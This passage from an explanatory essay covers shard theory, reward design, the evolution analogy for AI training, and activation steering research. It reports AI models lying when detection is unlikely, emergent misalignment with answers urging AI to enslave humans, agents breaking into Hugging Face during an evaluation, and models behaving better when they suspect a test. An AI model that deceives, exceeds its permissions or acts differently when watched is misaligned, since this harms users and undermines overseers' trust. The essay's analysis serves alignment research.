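The data on Swedish electricity customers show that genes can affect a preference too recent for evolution to have encoded directly. Inherited differences must influence such preferences through more general traits, and they could influence loyalty or fairness in the same way. To find out, researchers would have to trace the relevant genetic variants to the cells they affect. If the variants changed reward or learning in general, that would support an indirect influence. Direct encoding would be more plausible if they acted mainly on a circuit that responds to unfairness before a child has learned the concept.

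## What the human case suggests for training artificial systems

Most of the people who argued over Turner's essay work on AI safety and hoped to learn from human development how to train AI systems. They broadly agree that people start with innate rewards and learn most of what they care about. But they disagree about which part of this process AI developers should copy, and some think evolution is mainly a warning.

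### How training shapes values

CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) describes "shards" as influences on a person's decisions that become active in particular contexts. For example, someone who often finds it rewarding to see a friend smile develops a friendship shard, which affects what they do when friends are involved.

Turner and Pope think AI systems could acquire values in much the same way. The podcast AXRP (2023) introduced shard theory as a perspective that focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. The overview *Shard Theory* describes the theory's aim as explaining how the values an agent learns depend on its reinforcement schedule, the pattern of rewards it receives.

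The proposal for AI assumes that fairly simple innate rewards, combined with learning, usually produce people who care about others. It also assumes that AI training is similar enough to human learning for the same approach to work. If both are true, developers don't have to write down human values in full, which nobody knows how to do. They can instead find out which training experiences lead to which values and choose experiences that lead to the values they want.

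The learning rule in Byrnes's theory shows why experiences matter as well as reward. Suppose a developer gives an AI assistant a reward of 1 for each good answer, and the assistant can learn to value two features of an answer, that it is true and that it pleases the user. In the first ten examples, users ask for jokes, so the answers have only the second feature. In the next ten, users ask factual questions and are pleased to get true answers, so the answers have both features.

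With a learning rate of 0.2, the weight on pleasing the user reaches 0.89 after the jokes. The assistant now predicts the reward almost perfectly, which leaves little error to learn from, and each weight grows by only 0.05 during the factual questions. Other orders give different results:

| Twenty rewarded examples | Weight on truth | Weight on pleasing the user |
|---|---|---|
| Both features throughout | 0.50 | 0.50 |
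| Ten with pleasing only, then ten with both | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Ten with truth only, then ten with both | 0.95 | 0.05 |

All three assistants have received the same total reward, but they would behave very differently with a user who wanted to hear something false. Psychologists call this effect blocking, and Leon Kamin demonstrated it in rats in the 1960s. A large neural network is far more complicated than this rule, but the example shows why Turner and Pope want to study the whole course of training.

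The premise that people's innate rewards are simple is doubtful, because researchers know what only a few of the cell types in the hypothalamus and brainstem do. If human kindness depends on elaborate innate circuits, a system with simple rewards might learn much as people do and never become kind. Studying training would still be useful, because the order of experiences could matter just as much with elaborate rewards.

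Shard theory may also be incomplete as an account of people. ErisApprentice (2024) argued in *Shard Theory* that the theory's emphasis on context fits some kinds of learning, such as conditioning, but that it neglects top-down influences, which may make values less tied to particular situations. For example, someone who becomes a vegetarian after reading a book may refuse meat from that day on at home, in restaurants and at weddings, without first being rewarded for it in each place.

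### Designing the reward

Byrnes and Marblestone think the innate rewards deserve most of the attention. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes (2025) says that the reward function, the rule that determines how much reward an AI system gets, is a tiny part of the code with a huge effect on the result. For example, AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, could get +1 for winning and −1 for losing. If a programmer swapped the two numbers, the same program would become an expert at losing. Yet he says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend only a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be.

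Marblestone similarly complains in Asterisk that AI researchers have largely mastered the design of networks and learning rules but have neglected the signals that train them. He told Patel that researchers like mathematically simple signals, such as how well a model predicts the next word. Evolution may have produced many signals that train different parts of the brain at different stages of development.

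An intricate reward function can take up very little of the genome. Patel pointed out that a reward function can be a single line of code. A thousand lines of 50 characters would take up 50 kilobytes, less than a thousandth of the roughly 64 megabytes of functional human DNA. The genome also has to wire up the detectors that the reward function relies on, and Marblestone thinks much of the genome's information about the brain is used for this wiring.

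He and Byrnes therefore want neuroscientists to work out how human rewards lead to compassion, so that AI developers can design a reward function with similar effects. Marblestone suggests comparing the innate circuits of related species that have different social instincts. He also mentions that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton became more hopeful about AI safety because maternal instinct lets a baby strongly influence a more intelligent and powerful mother. Marblestone thinks this "wacky-sounding idea" could become a real, if speculative, research programme.

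Byrnes uses lying to show why reward functions are hard to design. A reward function can penalise only the lies it detects, so a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught. Suppose a system gains 1 point from a lie and loses 10 if someone notices. When the chance of detection is 50%, lying earns 1 − 5 = −4 points on average. When the chance is 1%, it earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. A capable system would learn to lie when it is unlikely to be caught.

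Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviourist" if it depends only on a system's visible behaviour and the state of the world. In *Reward Function Design*, a companion post, he argues that nearly all reward functions in AI research are of this kind and would eventually lead powerful systems to behave well only while they might be caught. People often behave well without that threat. Byrnes says, for example, that he would refuse to vaporise a planet of happy aliens in exchange for a bubble tea for his spouse, even if nobody would ever know. He thinks human social rewards depend partly on a person's thoughts, so an act can feel shameful even in secret. A reward function for AI might also have to depend on the system's thoughts.

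Even an excellent reward function would not fully determine the goals a system learns. Byrnes points out that many people avoid addictive drugs, which would be highly rewarding, because they don't want to become addicted. Their learned values outweigh the reward. This is good for them, but a programmer who had designed their reward function would have lost control of the result. AI researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. A system learns goals that fit its past rewards, but in a new situation those goals lead it away from what the reward function favours.

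More training brings the system's desires closer to the reward function, which creates the opposite danger. If the reward includes human approval, the system might threaten people's families to get it. Byrnes has considered stopping some of this learning early, but he thinks that would cause other problems, and he offers no solution.

The proposal to copy human rewards also depends on how AI develops. Byrnes expects developers to turn to brain-like systems that keep learning from reward, because he doesn't think today's language models will lead to general intelligence. Marblestone acknowledges that if language models do lead to general intelligence, Byrnes's theory will have little relevance to AI safety. He adds that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain steers itself might not apply to a superintelligent machine.

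Even if AI becomes brain-like, the same rewards might produce different values in a system that learns differently and has a different upbringing. Readers of Byrnes's essay made a related point about his contrast between the week or so in which a person can learn to drive and the years of work and billions of dollars behind self-driving cars. They replied that a learner driver has already spent years in a world full of cars, and that engineers have been redesigning roads for human drivers for over a century. The driver's reward function explains little of the difference.

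Compassion may depend on experience. A human child is weak and dependent for years, and then lives among people of roughly equal strength who can refuse to cooperate. An AI system that could copy itself and work without sleep would have neither experience, so the rewards that make most children considerate might affect it quite differently.

### Simulations of evolved rewards

Computer simulations let researchers change the reward and the learner separately. In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman created a simulated world with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Each creature inherited two small neural networks. The first stayed fixed for life and provided the creature's innate rewards by rating how good its situation was. The second chose actions and learned to repeat those that improved the rating.

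Nobody told the creatures which situations were good, but those with useful ratings tended to live longer and leave more offspring, so evolution improved the ratings over the generations. Populations that both learned and evolved generally survived longest. Populations that only learned had random ratings, yet they did better than those that only evolved. Ackley and Littman suggested that a good rating network is easier to find by chance than a good set of actions. For example, a creature that likes being near plants can learn how to reach them.

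Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg (2010) asked directly which reward function would be best for an animal's fitness. They defined the best reward as the *r* that gives the highest average value of

*F*(*A*, *r*, *W*)

where *F* is the fitness an animal achieves over its life, *A* is its method of learning and *W* is the world it lives in. They tried many reward functions, let a simulated animal learn from each one for a lifetime and compared the results.

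In one experiment, the animal lived on a grid with two boxes that could hold food. It had to open a box and eat the food straight away, and its fitness rose whenever it was not hungry. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first half of the animal's life. The best reward functions rewarded opening a box, even an empty one, as well as eating, although only eating improved fitness. Animals with this reward would have looked to an observer as if they were playing, but they already knew how to open boxes when the food arrived. Animals rewarded only for eating had no reason to learn until then.

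In the other experiment, the animal could eat only when it was not thirsty. Thirst had no direct effect on its fitness, yet the best reward functions gave more reward when it was not thirsty. The extra reward helped because the animal had limited time and a simple way of learning. An animal that could work out the whole chain from drinking to eating would have done just as well with a reward for eating alone.

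These results support Marblestone's view that useful innate rewards can be more numerous and specific than the goal they serve. They also support the objection to copying human rewards, because the best reward *r* depends on *A* and *W*. If evolution tuned human rewards, it tuned them for how humans learn and for our ancestors' childhoods. But the simulated worlds were tiny, and none of the creatures had to learn to care about anyone else.

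AI developers face a similar problem. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* explains that the true measure of a task is often something like 1 for success and 0 for failure, which gives a learner little feedback. Experts therefore substitute a more frequent reward and adjust it until the system performs well. According to the paper, a reward chosen this way can be overfitted to one learning algorithm. Some human rewards may similarly be overfitted to human brains.

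### Building in structure

Zador argued in 2019 that animals learn quickly because they are born with highly structured brains, and that AI researchers should look for compact innate structure to build into their systems instead of relying so heavily on learning. A genomic bottleneck might even help such systems by keeping only the structure that is useful in many situations. In a small example from the g-network experiments, a simulated runner ran normally instead of sliding on its back.

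Language models have advanced greatly since then without following his advice. They start with random weights in a fairly general design called a transformer, and much of their progress has come from more data, more computing power and better training. In 2019 they could write a few plausible paragraphs, and now they can write complex software and solve advanced problems in mathematics.

Zador could still be right about animals. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by early adolescence, while developers train large language models on trillions, so inherited structure may help explain why people need far fewer. But developers have less reason to compress what they build in. As Patel pointed out to Marblestone, people can copy digital minds, so it makes sense to store more in them. Evolution has to pass everything through DNA, whereas a developer can copy every weight of a trained model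 and start the next round of training from there.

His proposal is also mainly about ability. An innate structure that lets a robot walk after an hour's practice would not make it considerate. To influence values, the structure would have to include something like the detectors and rewards that Byrnes and Marblestone want to understand.

### The comparison with evolution

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, draws a much darker lesson: "You don't get what you train for." On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he explained that a taste for sweet and fatty food led our ancestors to eat healthily because such food was scarce. Better technology, which produced foods like Oreos and Doritos, then turned a small difference between what people wanted and what was good for them into a large one. He expects AI systems that are helpful today to change in a similar way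 as they become more powerful.

The larger mismatch concerns reproduction. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, but people don't try to spread their genes as widely as possible, and many use contraception. Soares and Yudkowsky infer that training a system hard for one result can leave it with quite different aims. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* gives a reason why developers might not notice those aims. Nobody can predict a person's behaviour by reading their DNA, and AI engineers know even less about how a model's billions of weights relate to its behaviour.

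Soares has described a possible "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields but its good behaviour does not. Yudkowsky thinks abilities would extend further than good behaviour because the world corrects false beliefs. For example, if a system overestimates a bridge's strength, the bridge's collapse will reveal the error. Nothing comparable corrects a system that has the wrong goal but behaves well in training.

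Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replied that evolution and AI training work too differently for the comparison to be useful. Evolution changes the genome slightly once per generation. If a brain changes twice per second, that adds up to about 1.2 billion changes in 20 years, all lost at death except what the person has passed on through culture. Evolution has no way to correct a child who starts to learn something bad for its fitness. Developers adjust the weights of the system they will release, and they can watch what it does and correct it.

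Pope also denies that modern humans are an example of a trained system behaving differently in a new environment. A child who grows up with ice cream learns to want it by tasting it and finding it rewarding, and did not first learn their tastes in a world without it. Our ancestors and modern people started with similar innate rewards but learned in different surroundings, so Pope calls them different "training runs". The right comparison in AI would be two models trained with the same program on different data, and nobody would be surprised if those models behaved differently.

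This is a good reply to anyone who treats contraception as a direct forecast of what AI will do. The access argument is another reason to be cautious about the comparison. Evolution could not attach a desire to genetic fitness, because no sense organ detects it and our ancestors had no concept of it. But language models train on text about honesty and helpfulness before developers start to reward them for either. One reader of Byrnes's essay on reward design suggested that this early training gives a model many possible ways of behaving, and that later rewards select among them.

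But the worry about AI does not depend on evolution. Pope thinks learning within a lifetime is a better guide, and people who avoid addictive drugs show that learned values can depart from rewards within a single life. The developer directly rewarded the assistant that valued pleasing answers over true ones, and every answer it gave in training was good. Close control over training helps only if developers can tell whether the system has learned to value pleasing answers or true ones.

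Pope writes in a footnote that he doesn't find human learning especially informative about AI, only much more informative than evolution. He still expects most methods for making AI systems safe to keep working as the systems improve, because training a model to act a certain way mainly makes it more likely to act similarly in similar situations. He sees more risk in systems that repeatedly choose or rewrite their own training data, since small changes could build up and lead them away from human values.

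In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is not a great analogy but thinks Pope's account explains too little of human progress. Pope credits much of it to culture, which lets people pass on what they have learned. Byrnes adds that people can judge which ideas make sense and keep building on the good ones. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics without receiving any new data. An AI system with this ability could invent options that its developers had never tested it on, much as people invented contraception. Pope's argument does not show that the system's values would generalize well to those situations, and Byrnes is mostly pessimistic that they would.

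The AI testing organisation METR investigated OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), it reported that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how the evaluation's scorer worked. This is only suggestive evidence that their aims had diverged from the rewarded task, because understanding the scorer could also help them score higher.

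## Whether AI developers can reach a learned concept where the genome cannot

The access argument does not apply to developers as it does to the genome, because language models learn what honesty and cruelty are before developers start training them with rewards. A developer can wait until a model has learned a concept, look for it inside the network and then decide what to train.

| | Genome | AI developer |
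|---|---|---|
| Timing of instructions | Before the brain learns anything | Before, during or after training |
| Inspection | None | Can record the activity of every artificial neuron |
| Feedback | Survival and offspring, over generations | Test results, often within hours |
| Ways to pick out a concept | Fixed cues, such as a taste or a looming shape | Examples, measurements and ordinary language |

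Evolution still has the advantage of many more trials, since developers have little time to test a model before they release it. If Byrnes is right about predictors, the genome also builds circuits that keep learning, so they can follow a concept as it changes. A developer who has located a concept may have to locate it again after further training.

### Fitting a direction

As a network processes text, its artificial neurons produce numbers called activations. Many concepts seem to correspond to a direction, a particular combination of these numbers that rises when the concept is present. The simplest way to find one has four steps:

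1. Collect some texts that contain the concept and some that don't, and record the network's activations for each.
2. Subtract the average activations of the second group from those of the first. The result is the direction.
3. Test the direction on new texts. Multiply each activation by the matching number in the direction and add up the products. A high score should mean that the concept is present.
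4. Add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes, or subtract it, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Researchers call this steering.

The last step is necessary because a direction might reveal that a concept is present without having any effect on what the model does.

As an invented example, take a network with three neurons and look for the concept "death".

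| Text | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A funeral | 6, 2, 1 | 20 |
| An obituary | 4, 2, 3 | 12 |
| A wedding | 2, 4, 1 | 0 |
| A recipe | 0, 4, 3 | −8 |

The first two texts average 5, 2, 2 and the last two average 1, 4, 2. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction 4, −2, 0. The average scores of the two groups are 16 and −4, so a sensible cut-off is halfway between them, at 6. A new text about reading a will has activations of 5, 3, 2 and scores 14, which is correctly above the cut-off. One about a dead car battery has 2, 3, 2 and scores 2, which is correctly below it. But a text about a painful divorce has 5, 2, 3 and scores 16, which is wrongly above it. The direction may have picked up sadness, because both of the original texts about death were sad.

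Suppose the network is writing a story about a picnic, with activations of 1, 3, 2 and a score of −2. Steering the network by adding the direction changes the activations to 5, 1, 2 and the score to 18. If the story then turns to mortality, the direction affects the network's behaviour.

The same procedure would work on Anna and Ben, the invented pair with opposite codes for death and holidays, because it measures each brain after it has learned. Subtracting the code for "holiday" from the code for "death" gives 1, −1, 1, −1 for Anna and −1, 1, −1, 1 for Ben. One of Turner's readers imagined DNA similarly searching a brain that had already learned, using ten pictures of trees. Such searches are now routine in artificial networks, and Turner helped develop steering.

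A developer can start with only the concept's name. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) gave a language model short descriptions of concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and had it write texts that included them. Each concept had 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without. The tests included hard cases in which a related word had a different meaning, as in the dead battery example. Subtracting averages was among the best ways to detect a concept in two small models from Google, but for steering, no method worked as well as instructing the model to include the concept.

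Sparse autoencoders did poorly on both tasks. These networks break activations down into a large set of directions, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance, so they have to work out afterwards what each feature represents and label it. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that the labels were part of the problem. When they matched features to the topic tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, the features steered almost as well as a common form of light fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples). The features still did not steer as well as a written instruction, and naming a concept is often the best way to reach it in a model that understands language.

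### When steering fails

An average can hide many failures. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, fitted directions for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. Each direction was

*s* = average of [*a*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *a*(*x*, *y*⁻)]

where *x* is a question, *y*⁺ is an answer that shows the behaviour, *y*⁻ is one that doesn't, and *a* stands for the activations. They then added *s* to the activations on new questions and measured whether the model became more inclined to give the answer that shows the behaviour. On average it did, but in about a third of cases it became less inclined. For individual behaviours, the share of such cases ranged from 3% to 50%.

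The researchers also fitted directions for the same behaviour using seven kinds of prompt. These directions were often quite different, with similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. Yet they worked about equally well, so it is misleading to speak of *the* direction for a behaviour. Steering was most reliable when the differences for individual questions all pointed in much the same direction. In his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) concluded that a single straight direction is too simple to capture some behaviours.

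Developers may sometimes fail to reach a concept because the model does not encode it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorted failed steering attempts by cause. In the most common type of failure, the model did not seem to encode the concept at all for that prompt. This accounted for 30% to 90% of failures, depending on the type of concept.

Results for character traits have been more encouraging. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a method for finding "persona vectors". The method starts from a plain-language description of a trait and again subtracts one average from another. Developers can subtract the vector to weaken the trait, or watch for movement along it during training. Runjin Chen and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2025, tested it on evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, in two small models. The further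 fine-tuning moved a model along a trait's vector, the more strongly the model showed that trait afterwards, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.97.

### Small changes with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, and some answers said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It did not happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, so the code alone can't explain the change. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly harm a user.

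In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to look for what had changed inside GPT-4o after fine-tuning on bad advice. They steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and found 10 that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the ordinary GPT-4o made the model's answers malicious, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions made their answers much less malicious.

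The model may have learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, including nasty ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice would then strengthen a nasty character, because such a character is likely to give bad advice, and the model would also show the character's other habits.

Once a model has learned a concept, a small amount of information can be enough to select it. Identifying one feature out of 2.1 million takes only 21 bits, and a few more could set its strength. A sentence such as "Look after your children" would be useless in DNA, but it can guide a trained model because the model has already learned the concepts the sentence uses. Nearly all the information is in the model's billions of weights, and fine-tuning only has to select from it.

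Another experiment by Wang and colleagues fits this account. They used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a reasoning model, giving each of its answers a single score that was higher for bad advice. These scores contain far less information than written answers to copy, but they also led to broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues concluded that such misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

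In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four openly available models. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made 17% to 35% of the models' answers misaligned. The researchers then took versions trained on good advice and steered them with one feature at a time. Of 126 features that looked relevant, 25 caused misalignment. The strongest, in Google's Gemma 3 27B, raised the rate to 62%. Features picked at random from those that had changed most during fine-tuning had almost no effect.

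Steering could also reduce misalignment. Strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut misalignment in one medical model from 27.5% to 1.25%. But in two of the four models, the feature that was best at causing misalignment did not consistently remove it across the three subjects.

Vetter and colleagues also looked for web pages that activated the harmful features and found many about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these pages did not make the models coherently misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that another model had written on the same themes made up to 10% of their responses coherently misaligned. One possible reason is that the questions and answers attach an existing character to the role of assistant, which would make the training data, in their words, an "efficient pointer rather than new content". They have not ruled out that something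 about AI-written text caused the effect instead.

The change to the weights can also be specified with relatively few numbers. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which a single "rank-1" adapter was enough to cause emergent misalignment. Such an adapter multiplies one column of numbers by one row and adds the result to a table of weights. For a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, 8,000 numbers determine the changes to 16 million weights.

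The smallest useful change so far improved a model's mathematics. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) adjusted a model with more than seven billion weights by training only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Fixed formulas spread these numbers over the whole network. With 13 trained numbers, reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on school-level word problems from 76% to 91%, while learning by copying worked solutions raised it to only 83%. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers to get close to their best performance.

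Twenty-six bytes are too few to teach a model arithmetic, and Morris and colleagues suspect that the model already had the necessary knowledge and learned only a different style, such as writing out longer solutions. The gain may also be smaller than it first appears, because in a second set of their tests the same model rose from 88% to 92%. They tested only mathematics, so the result shows that very little information can bring out an existing ability, but not that 26 bytes could install a value.

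If a small change can give a model a good trait, a small change can also remove it, and developers may not notice. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples in different proportions and found that misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature was already more active when only 5% was bad, though the model still passed every test for misalignment. Training the misaligned GPT-4o on only 120 examples of secure code reversed the damage, reducing its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. Wang and colleagues warn that this may not work for other kinds of misalignment.

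### Training on written principles

Developers can also train a model on a written description of the values they want, without searching for a direction. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic describe one method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). A model answers requests, criticises each answer against a written principle and rewrites it, and the developers train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better, and these choices provide the reward for further training. Both stages rely on the model's existing understanding of the words in the principles.

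In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer document, *Claude's Constitution*, describing the character it wants its Claude models to have. In it, Anthropic asks Claude not to tell even white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing present. An innate detector could hardly recognise a white lie, since "I love it" can be honest from one person and a lie from another. A language model, however, has been trained on many stories in which people tell white lies. Anthropic says that Claude uses the document to write training examples and to rank possible answers. Anthropic also acknowledges in the document that training is imperfect and that a version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values.

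Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2025) tried this kind of training on two OpenAI models. They wrote a short set of principles against deceiving people, trained the models to reason about these principles before acting, and then tested them in many situations unlike those in training. The share of situations in which the model secretly withheld or distorted information fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models' reasoning often mentioned that they were probably being tested, and further experiments indicated that this made them behave better. The figures may therefore overstate how honest the models would be in situations that did not look like tests.

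Principles also leave room for interpretation. Jifan Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 300,000 scenarios in which two reasonable values conflict, such as helping a business and treating its customers fairly. Twelve leading models gave markedly different responses in over 70,000 of them. Where OpenAI's models disagreed most with one another, they were much more likely to break the company's published rules. Zhang and colleagues traced many of these cases to contradictions or gaps in the rules. A developer can name fairness in a principle without specifying how much it should count against everything else.

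### From a concept to a motive

Real features can be misleading in the same way as the invented example, where a divorce scored as highly as a death. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it state more falsehoods, while a sarcasm feature did increase falsehoods. A developer who monitored only the first feature could miss a model that had started to mislead people. More varied test cases reduce this risk, but only for the confusions that someone thinks to test.

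A concept might also move as training continues, though some evidence so far is reassuring about small changes. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes how researchers found a direction for honesty in Llama 3.3 70B, then made the model misaligned by fine-tuning it on risky financial advice. The model's score on an honesty test fell from 56% to 46%. Steering with the old direction raised the score to 79%, so the direction still worked. Steering was much less effective against the other bad behaviour. Fine-tuning had raised the rate of misaligned answers from zero to about 41%, and the better of two steering methods reduced it only to about 21%.

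Finding a concept in a system also doesn't show that the system has learned to pursue it. A con artist needs to understand honesty well in order to deceive people. Similarly, a model could use its concept of honesty to predict which answers a grader will reward, while having learned to pursue only the reward. Steering shows that researchers can change a model's behaviour by intervening on a direction, but not what guides the model without that intervention.

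Turner's three options were that the genome reaches learned concepts in a way developers could copy, that it reaches them in a way developers can't copy, or that it can't directly reach most of them. Experiments on artificial networks can't show which is true of the genome. They do show that developers can reach many learned concepts in present systems, though imperfectly. But developers do this by measuring the network after it has learned or by using language it has learned, and DNA can do neither. Their success is therefore not evidence that the genome evolved a way to reach learned concepts. The third option could still be true, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent developers from reaching those concepts.

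The reader who proposed the ten pictures of trees thought the method probably works in many current networks, but he expected powerful AI systems to develop concepts that people would find strange. For example, people treat a coin toss as random because they can't calculate the result. A system that could calculate it from the coin's spin and the air currents might have little use for the concept of a fair toss. If its concepts of harm or consent differed from ours in a similar way, a direction fitted to familiar examples might match the human concept on all of those examples but not on others. Developers can test a direction only on cases that people can judge, and a very capable system would also act in cases that people can't judge.
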